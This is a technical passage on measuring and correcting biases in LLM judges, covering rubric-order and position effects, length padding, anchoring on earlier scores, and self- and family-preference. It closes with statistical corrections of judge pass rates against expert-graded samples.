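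A judge that scores one output at a time can still be affected by the order in which the rubric lists the grades. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on text by rearranging the descriptions of the grades from 1 to 5, so that each grade appeared equally often in each place. A judge with no position bias would pick the grade in each place about 20% of the time. When grading summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the grade listed first 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the grade listed last 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both the first and last places.

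When the judges graded several criteria in one call, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its average score, by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant for 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The same effect could occur in AnaBench, which asks for five grades in one call.

Averaging scores over several different orders helped most. With ten orders, the more biased judges agreed better with human ratings. Three orders gave about 70% of the total improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, but adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale cut it by about a third.

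Xu and colleagues report that averaging scores over balanced orders, instead of using one fixed order, changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. This probably overstates the effect of position bias. With a fixed order and no randomness, the judge gives almost the same whole-number score every time, so two or more of the four answers will often tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders breaks those ties and can change the winner even if the judge has no position preference. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest bias of the six judges, but its top-ranked answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

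### Bias and run-to-run variation

Judges can also give different scores for the same prompt, as GLM 5.2 did when it regraded the same code in DataClawEval. In *MM-JudgeBias*, the variance between repeated scores was 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.4 for the Prometheus-Vision models. These are standard deviations of about 0.4 and 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation but not bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest tilts in the study by Norman and colleagues, but both had a repeat reliability above 0.95.

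A swap test needs a control in which the judge sees the same prompt twice, with the order unchanged. If the judge changes its verdict on 8% of pairs in the control and on 30% when the order is swapped, the change in order accounts for roughly 22 of those 30 percentage points.

If the changes were only noise, each slot would win both times in about the same number of pairs. In the worked example, the first slot won both times in 45 pairs and the second in 15, a split that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The excess of 30 pairs shows that the judge prefers the first slot. The other 30 changes could be noise, or the order could have pushed the judge toward the first slot in some pairs and toward the second in others.

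In SciVisAgentBench, Ai and colleagues shuffle the criteria between trials, which keeps any one criterion from always benefiting from its position in the list. Shuffling turns a fixed bias into random variation, which shrinks only when the evaluator averages several trials. With a single trial per output, shuffling can make individual scores noisier.

In their stability test, they also changed the prompt and sometimes hid the reference image. The median standard deviation for Claude Opus 4.6 was zero, so its score never changed on at least half of the tasks.

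The published figures may not include the changed prompts. According to the paper's text, they cover both the repeats and the changes, but the results caption mentions only five repeated trials. A median of zero is plausible for five repeats of one prompt, but it would be surprising if the judge saw the reference image in only some trials.

To find out which prompt changes affect the scores, an evaluator should run the normal prompt and each changed version five times each, then report the average shift in score for each change. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and showing the agent's image before the reference raises the average by 0.8 points across 50 tasks. That shift is far too large to be noise, and it would affect every score if the software always used that order.

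### Length and completeness

Length bias is a preference for longer outputs beyond what their quality justifies. It is harder to measure than position bias because longer outputs are often better. For example, an analysis that covers five findings from a figure will usually be longer than one that covers two, and it deserves a higher grade for completeness.

A simple correlation between length and score is weak evidence for or against length bias. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and concluded that length bias is now small. But if the longer answers in a test tend to be better, even an unbiased judge should show a clear positive correlation, so correlations this close to zero need an explanation.

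Comparing the judge's preference for length with people's is more informative. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did. Llama 3.3 70B favoured them by 9.9 points more, although its correlation in the study by Norman and colleagues was only 0.0011, among the lowest. Two smaller models favoured longer responses slightly less than people did. Leaving out the benchmark's three least valid judges raises the average bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points, so a judge that is better overall may still have more length bias.

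Zou and colleagues measure length bias the same way they measure informativeness bias. Length bias is the difference between a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. This measure and the one in *PRIMEAPE* both treat human preferences as correct, although people may also favor an answer because it is long.

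Padding an answer avoids much of this difficulty because it adds length without changing the content. In an early test, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating list items in different words. All the judges were somewhat vulnerable to this padding, but GPT-4 was much less so than the others.

Lee and colleagues wrote padded versions of 200 answers by hand, adding redundant sentences that left the meaning unchanged. The judges then chose between the original and padded versions, seeing each pair in both orders. The robustness score is the share of choices that went to the original. All five judges were less robust to padding than to order, and some strongly preferred the padded answers.

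Part of that difference comes from the scoring. A perfect judge gets 100% on the order test, but on the padding test a judge that rates the two versions as equally good, and so picks one at random, gets 50%. A padding score near 50% could therefore mean that length doesn't affect the judge's choices. A score well below 50% is a clear fault, because the judge is then choosing the padded version more often, even though the padding adds only filler.

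Overall accuracy doesn't reveal length bias. LLaVA-Critic-7B was the most accurate of the small judges that Laskar and colleagues tested on charts, but it also had the most length bias. Its repeated scores did not measurably vary in *MM-JudgeBias*, so repeating its judgments would not have revealed the bias either.

For scientific analyses, an evaluator can make three versions of the same text:

| Version | Completeness grade | Clarity grade |
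|---|---|---|
| Original, with five correct findings | Baseline | Baseline |
| Padded, with the same five findings restated | Should not change | May fall |
| Shortened, with two findings removed | Should fall | Should barely change |

The shortened version shows how much the grade depends on real content. If removing two findings lowers the completeness grade by 0.6 points on average and padding raises it by 0.3, then padding affects the grade about as much as one finding does. A person should check that the padding adds no new claims, because even changing "a rise" to "a sharp rise" adds a claim the judge could credit.

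Padding tests use answers with the same content, so they don't show whether length can outweigh an error. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests this by pairing short correct answers with long wrong ones, and long correct answers with short wrong ones. The hardest pairs set a bare correct answer against a long, well-structured but wrong chain of reasoning. Both kinds of pair are important because a judge that favored short answers would do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

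### Earlier scores

Anchoring is a judge's tendency to stay close to a number or verdict it has already seen. (The anchors that describe each grade in a rubric are unrelated.) It can occur whenever software keeps an old score in the prompt, for example when an agent revises its work and resubmits it.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing an earlier score affected eight text-only judges. Each judge scored 20 fixed texts, including summaries and code reviews, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also saw an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about quality.

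| Judge | Average change in score | Change in share passing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically clear for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, but it was tiny for two of the others. It also varied by task, averaging 0.05 points for code reviews and 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of text.

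The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the extra information matters more than its value. Their results for a summary don't fit that pattern, because GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 points for every point added to the earlier one.

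The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prompt with that score included an attempt number that the plain revision note did not. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise the new one.

Neither prompt safeguard that the team tested reduced the drop in numerical scores. With GPT-4.1 and one summary, scores fell by 0.43 points with the normal prompt, by 0.63 when the judge was asked to analyse each criterion before scoring, and by 0.46 when it was warned to disregard earlier scores.

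The warning worked better on a classification task with human labels, where the judge checked whether messages complied with a set of rules. On 219 messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the wrong label. But the warning did not fully remove the label's effect on 222 other messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong. The judge corrected 29.7% of these without the old label and 22.5% with it.

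Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is the dependable safeguard. It takes no extra work, and it doesn't rely on the judge following an instruction to ignore the score.

### Regrading revised work

Suppose an analysis deserves a 3.8, the pass mark is 4, and the agent's revision deserves a 4.3. If the judge sees the old score and marks the revision down by 0.7 points, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on average, the revision gets a 3.6. The analysis then appears to have gotten worse, and the agent keeps revising work that should have passed.

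The judge should therefore grade each version in a new call that contains only the task, the figure, the rubric and that version. The call should not include attempt numbers, earlier critiques or file names such as "revised_final". An agent that needs feedback can still receive earlier critiques, as long as the judge that measures its progress does not.

Removing the old score does not make the two scores comparable if the agent revises only the work that failed. Some of those analyses failed because of noise in the judge's scores and would score higher on a second grading without any changes. Suppose every analysis deserves a 4.0 and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The analyses that score below 4.0 will average about 3.6. If the judge grades them again unrevised, they will average about 4.0, an apparent gain of 0.4 points.

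To avoid this, the evaluator can regrade the original when grading the revision, in separate calls, and compare only the new scores. A pairwise comparison also works if the judge sees the two versions in both orders and isn't told which is the revision. If the revision is much longer, the padding test shows how much of the increase in its score could come from length.

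## Testing for preference towards the judge's own model family

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias towards outputs of other models from the judge's developer or lineage. Both are hard to measure because a strong judge's outputs may be better. A model that reads plots well will probably write good analyses of them, so it should give those analyses high scores. To detect favouritism, an evaluator therefore needs a separate estimate of quality.

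### Separating preference from quality

Suppose a judge made by developer A gives analyses by A's agents an average score of 78 out of 100 and analyses by all other agents an average of 70. Experts give the same two groups of analyses averages of 74 and 71.

| | A's agents | Other agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Experts | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| Judge minus experts | +4 | −1 | 5 |

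The experts also think that A's agents are better, but only by 3 points. Those 3 points of the judge's 8-point gap reflect quality, and the other 5 are the excess. The general formula is a difference between two over-scores:

excess = (judge's score for own family − experts' score for own family) − (judge's score for others − experts' score for others)

Here it gives (78 − 74) − (70 − 71) = 4 − (−1) = 5. General leniency cancels out. If the judge added 6 points to every score, both over-scores would rise by 6 and the excess would still be 5.

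If the judge spreads its scores twice as widely as the experts do, a model from its own family that leads by 3 points on the experts' scores will lead by 6 on the judge's, and the extra 3 points will look like favouritism. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the judge's score gaps with the experts' among systems unrelated to the judge.

The excess also needs a margin of error. If the difference between the judge's and the experts' scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across the analyses in each group, and each group contains 100 analyses, the standard error of the excess is 15 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for an excess of 5 points then runs from about 0.8 to 9.2.

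A second judge can partly replace the experts. Suppose the other agents all come from developer B, and B's own model gives A's agents 72 and B's agents 71. A's agents then lead by 8 points with A's judge and by 1 point with B's judge. The 7-point difference is the sum of the two judges' preferences for their own families. The experts' scores show that 5 of those points come from A's judge and 2 from B's judge, which scored A's agents 2 points lower than the experts did and gave B's agents the same score as the experts. Without the experts, the evaluator would know the total but not how much each judge contributed.

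### Favouritism or general leniency

Noe and colleagues measured how much judges over-scored Japanese safety responses when the judges saw both the image and a reference answer. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o over-scored GPT-5, a model from its own family, by 0.85 points, more than it over-scored any other model. Gemini 3 Flash over-scored all five models, by 0.36 to 1.08 points.

GPT-4o over-scored GPT-5 by 0.85 points, but this is not evidence of favouritism by itself, because Gemini, which has no family tie to GPT-5, over-scored it by 0.90. GPT-4o's scores are suspicious because it over-scored the other four models by only 0.11 points on average, 0.74 less than GPT-5. The same difference for Gemini was about 0.26, which leaves roughly half a point that family preference could explain.

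This could also be because GPT-4o tends to mark down very short answers when it has a reference, and the open models wrote many of them. That would lower their scores and make GPT-5's stand out, even if GPT-4o had no preference for its own family. Noe and colleagues describe GPT-4o as accurate or strict with the open models, but it over-scored at least one of them by about half a point or more.

A judge can also be both lenient in general and biased towards its own model family. Gemini's largest over-score, 1.08, appears to be for its own responses. Its average over-score for the other four models was 0.60, so the excess for its own responses would be 0.48.

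The evidence from *MM-JudgeBias* is weaker. Lee and colleagues compared the scores that judges gave to responses from GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that judges tended to score their own responses higher. They didn't adjust for quality, and GPT-5 mini may well have written better responses than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Their comparison corresponds to the gap of 8 in the worked example rather than the excess of 5.

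### Twelve models grade each other's captions

The largest multimodal study is *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026). Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions as references and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

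The team's method, Philautia-Eval, separates preference from quality without using experts:

1. Average the scores for every combination of judge and caption writer, which gives a 12 × 12 table.
2. For each judge, subtract its mean score and divide by its standard deviation. This removes leniency and differences in how widely judges spread their scores.
3. For each caption writer, do the same across the twelve judges. This removes the quality of the captions, as the judges see it.

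After these steps, a judge's number for its own captions is its "philautia score". A score of 2 means the judge rated its own captions two standard deviations more favourably than the twelve judges did on average.

All twelve scores were positive, both with and without references. If the signs were independent coin flips, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4,000 for each setting. The table shows eight of the models, and its last column gives the corresponding score from Pomms, an ensemble of five of the judges.

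| Model that wrote the captions | Own score, with references | Own score, no references | Pomms, no references |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
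| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.67 |

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and invented a beekeeper. It gave its own caption full marks, while most of the other judges scored it below their average.

References raised some models' self-preference and lowered others', so an evaluator can't rely on a reference to prevent it.

The scores measure how unusual a judge's rating of its own captions is, but not how many points the preference adds. With twelve judges, the highest possible score is √11, or about 3.3. A judge would reach it if the other eleven agreed exactly and it rated its own captions even slightly higher. InternVL's 3.02 is therefore close to the maximum, but the preference may have raised its captions' ratings only slightly.

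One unusual judge can also distort a self-preference score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that it widened the spread of ratings for that model, which made Qwen's rating of its own captions look ordinary. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's self-preference score with references rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

Koyama and colleagues also found signs that models favour captions by related models. Four of the models use a Qwen language model as their base, although some come from other developers. Among these four, 9 of the 12 scores for one another's captions were positive. Of the 495 possible groups of four models, only one had a higher count. LLaVA-1.5 favoured both of its successors, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30.

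An evaluator should therefore check both who released each system and which base model it uses. Even that may not be enough, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other despite having no publicly known link.

Pomms combines judges using weights fitted to human ratings. The five-judge version contains GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. Its philautia scores were much closer to zero than the models' scores when judging their own captions, partly because averaging dilutes each judge's preference for its own captions. But adding a judge sometimes increased the bias, as GPT-4o and InternVL together scored 1.31, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone.

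The five-judge version agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one caption benchmark (Kendall's tau of 0.564, against 0.561) and slightly worse on another (0.590, against 0.615). A version with only the first three judges did better than GPT-4o on both, at 0.566 and 0.627, but had a higher philautia score (0.45, against 0.15).

All of this concerns short captions of everyday photographs. A scientific analysis is longer, which leaves more room for a model's style to show and could strengthen a judge's preference for its own family. But it also contains claims the judge can check, which could weaken that preference.

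### How quality can look like bias

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw comparison can mislead badly. Its judges, text-only models from four open families, compared answers to 194 general prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

Each number in the first two columns is the percentage of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties and reversed verdicts counted as half. The raw gap is how much more support the judge gave its own family than the other three families. The lift compares different judges of the same family's answers. (The team calculated the lifts from unrounded figures.)

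| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Raw gap (points) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, but the raw gap makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so answer quality exaggerated Qwen's bias and hid Yi's. Across the four families, the raw gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

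The average lift is 6.7 points, but part of this comes from the other judges favouring their own families. When a Llama judge favours Llama over Qwen, Qwen's support from judges outside its family falls. If all four judges had the same bias, each would add about 5 points to its own family's win rate in a pair. The difference between families remained after the team adjusted for human verdicts on some of the pairs.

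Position bias can mask family preference. In this experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and those pairs counted as half a win for each side. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the measured preference was 21.1 points. These pairs may differ from the rest, so this is not a corrected estimate. Still, when a judge has strong position bias, a small measured preference does not show that it is free of family preference.

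The preference was large enough to affect results. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of all four judges with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Some judges mark themselves down

Another approach is to compare only answers of about equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 text prompts. They treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale.

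Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The team measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

| Judge | Chose its own answer (%) | Baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
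| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9 | 27.1 | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly disfavoured them. An evaluator therefore cannot assume which way a judge is biased, or subtract a standard amount from every judge's scores for its own family. Accurate judges can also be biased, since six of the models that favoured their own answers could identify the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a clear difference.

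GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. The method therefore probably treated some pairs of answers as equal when they were not.

The baseline also does not remove a general preference for style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. If LongCat writes long answers and every judge likes long answers, LongCat will often choose its own. The baseline won't reflect this, because LongCat's answers never appear in it. Showing the same pairs to other judges would help. If they also chose LongCat's answers 74% of the time, the result would be little evidence of self-preference.

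The team had judges pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. Most of that reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Bias in the other three fell by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the team calculated the 31.5% average.

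### Why judges might favour their own family

One proposed cause of this preference is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, and the text's perplexity is low when those probabilities are high overall. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity under that model, and the model may rate it higher for that reason, even when it is no better.

Awuni and colleagues found that their judges assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 to other answers, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because good writing may be both more predictable and more deserving of a high score.

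Shared training data could also make the writing of related models familiar to a judge. Koyama and colleagues suggest this for the LLaVA models. LLaVA-NeXT reused training data and a trained component from LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model. But this explanation is an inference from the models' history, since nobody retrained a model without the shared data to see whether the preference disappeared.

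A judge may also respond to being told who the author is. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task that involved no writing. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences as ingredients for a story, then graded one another's choices on a seven-point scale.

Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own choices a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its choices highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

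The team then labelled the same choices as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges scored a choice 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

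A follow-up used research proposals, which are closer to scientific analysis. The self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues take their results as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because judges didn't favour their own choices even though each model had a recognizable pattern of choosing. This is weak evidence about analyses in prose. The models wrote none of the sentences, so the wording could not have been more familiar to one judge than to another. The experiment does show that a label can change a score when the content stays the same.

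Evaluators should therefore remove author labels before grading. File paths, code comments and log headers can also contain model names, and a prompt for revising work may refer to "your previous answer". Deleting these takes little effort, but it doesn't remove wording that is familiar to the judge.

To test whether wording affects the scores, the evaluator can have an unrelated model rewrite every analysis in one plain style. After checking that the claims and numbers are unchanged, the evaluator has the judge grade the analyses again. If the judge's excess for its own family falls from 5 points to 1, the original wording probably caused most of it. Experts need to score the rewritten versions too, because rewriting can improve a badly written analysis.

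### When the judges' own models still do badly

Self-preference does not always decide a ranking. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on investigating hacked computers and planning repairs. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded the written reports, including their own, and the team averaged the three judges' scores.

Claude came first overall, but Gemini was 22nd at finding problems and last at planning repairs. GPT-5.4 Pro was 8th and 16th, respectively. Several open models with no judge from the same family did better than both. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro favoured themselves as judges, the effect was too small to put them near the top.

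Averaging the three judges' scores limits the effect of self-preference, since a judge that gives itself 6 extra points raises its own average by only 2. The rubric may also have reduced favouritism, because Wang and colleagues divided the work into 280 specific checks, such as whether a report identified a particular malicious file and gave evidence for it. Such checks leave a judge less room for favouritism than grading general quality does. But the rankings don't show how much of Claude's lead came from the scores it gave itself. Measuring that would require comparing the three judges' scores separately.

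### Family preference in scientific benchmarks

In AnaBench, GPT-4.1-mini graded only systems built on InternVL and Qwen models. None of these came from OpenAI, so ordinary self-preference and preference for its developer's models cannot explain the results. GPT-4.1-mini was a good judge for that comparison, but it would be a poor one for adding a GPT-based agent to the same ranking without further checks.

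GPT-4.1-mini could still prefer one model over another when neither is related to it. Qwen3-VL-8B beat InternVL-3.5-8B by only 0.94 points, so a one-point preference could reverse their order. GPT-4.1-mini might also favour a system trained on text written by OpenAI models, if any were.

Comparing one base model with and without the improved agent is safer. If the judge favours Qwen's style by 2 points, it adds 2 points to both versions' scores and the difference between them stays the same. This no longer holds if training changes the model's style, and training on published analyses and on Gemini's plans and critiques may have changed it.

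A second judge from another developer could test for these effects. Regrading 300 analyses from each of the six baseline models would cost about $810 at the team's reported price. Gemini would be an awkward judge of the trained agents, which learned from its examples, so a Claude model would be better.

The problem is more direct in SciVisAgentBench, where the main judge was Claude Opus 4.6 and each agent ranked higher running Claude Sonnet 4.5 than running GPT-5.2. The Claude versions also completed more tasks, which explains at least part of their lead.

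The published expert ratings don't cover GPT-5.2's pictures, so they can't show whether family preference accounts for any of the rest. If the experts graded those pictures for the same tasks, their ratings would supply the missing half of the formula. A cheaper first check would be to regrade the saved pictures with GPT-5.2, which Ai and colleagues have already tested as a judge. If each judge scores its own family higher on the same pictures, at least one of them is probably biased.

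## Correcting, combining and reporting the scores

An evaluator can still get a good estimate of an agent's average quality from a faulty judge by measuring the judge's errors and adjusting for them. This requires a small random sample of outputs that both experts and the judge have graded.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 analyses by an agent and passes 60% of them. Experts and the judge also grade another 200 analyses by the same agent. In that sample, the judge passes 95% of the analyses the experts passed (sensitivity 0.95) and fails 70% of those the experts failed (specificity 0.70).

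The judge's 60% includes bad analyses that it passed by mistake. If t is the true share of good analyses, then

pass rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for t, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

t = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

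Here it gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. Of the 1,000 analyses, about 462 are good, and the judge passes 439 of them. It also passes 161 of the 538 bad ones.

The same judge would slightly underrate an excellent agent, passing 92% of its work when 95% is good. The measured gap between two agents is therefore 0.65 times the true gap.

### Correcting scores on a scale

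For scores on a scale, the evaluator can add the average difference between the experts' and the judge's scores:

corrected average = judge's average on the large sample + average of (expert − judge) on the small sample

If the judge gives 1,000 plots an average of 6.2 out of 10, and experts score another 100 plots an average of 0.8 points lower than the judge does, the corrected average is 5.4. In AnaBench, the judge gave lower scores than the experts, so the correction would raise the judge's scores.

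This method also works for pass rates if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with a tuned version:

experts' average + w × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small sample)

With w = 1, this is the plain difference correction, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value lies in between and depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the experts'. For a rubric with grades of 0, 1 and 2, the evaluator can instead replace each of the judge's grades with the average score experts gave to outputs with that grade. In simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues, this gave narrower intervals when the two sets of scores weren't linearly related.

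All of these methods correct averages, not the scores of single outputs. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tried adjusting individual scores from text judges, with mixed results. On one set of summaries, the adjustment lowered many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores from 5 to 4, and Kendall's tau between the model's scores and human ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

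A corrected score has sampling error from both the large judged sample and the small expert sample. For the sensitivity and specificity formula, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/f + t² × a(1 − a)/g] / (a + b − 1)²

where p is the judge's pass rate on n outputs, a is its sensitivity, b is its specificity, and f and g are the numbers of outputs that the experts failed and passed. The table applies each method to the example above, assuming that the experts failed 108 of their 200 analyses and passed 92.

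| Method | Estimate (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | ±3.0 |
| Experts alone | 46 | ±6.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 46 | ±9.1 |
| Average difference | 46 | ±6.4 |
| Tuned difference (w = 0.56) | 46 | ±5.5 |

The judge alone has the smallest margin, but the corrected estimate is far outside its interval of 57% to 63%. The sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than ignoring the judge, and grading an unlimited number of analyses would only reduce its margin to 7.8 points. The tuned difference does best, making the judge's 1,000 grades worth about 115 extra expert grades, which is useful but far from enough to replace experts.

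Lee, Zeng and colleagues also compare their formula with using experts alone. If half of the outputs are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the formula to give a smaller variance. None of the seven judges they tested on chat comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

They give an example in which about 200 expert labels bring the interval's width below 10 points. This is a poor guide to how many labels an evaluator needs, because the part of the interval below zero is cut off. The judge passes 30% of outputs and has a specificity of 0.70, so the estimated true rate is zero. In the earlier example, 200 labels give a width of about 18 points, and a width of 10 would take nearly 500 labels even if the judge scored an unlimited number of outputs.

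A weak judge adds almost nothing under any method. When Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated win rates between chat models, the tuned method gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, about a third as wide as those from the sensitivity and specificity formula. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each small sample alone would have given intervals at least as narrow.

### Why a correction may fail on another agent

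Subtracting the judge's average error on one agent may not suit another agent, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. The average error also depends on how much of the agent's work is good. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the judge overrates an agent whose work is 80% good by 2 points, because there are few bad analyses for it to pass by mistake. It overrates the agent in the example by 14 points. Subtracting 2 points from that agent's 60% would give 58%, when the true rate is 46%.

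The sensitivity and specificity formula handles this case correctly, which is the main reason to use it despite its wide intervals. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every agent. The judge may catch a weak agent's obvious mistakes but miss a strong agent's subtle ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Two text judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to biology exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

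| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One sensitivity and specificity correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity corrections | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Separate tuned differences | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same correction for different models' answers made the error much worse. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model's score separately with the same formula gave intervals more than 90 points wide. The tuned differences had the right sign but were about three times too large. Both judges probably relied on the same labelled questions, so one unrepresentative sample could explain both errors.

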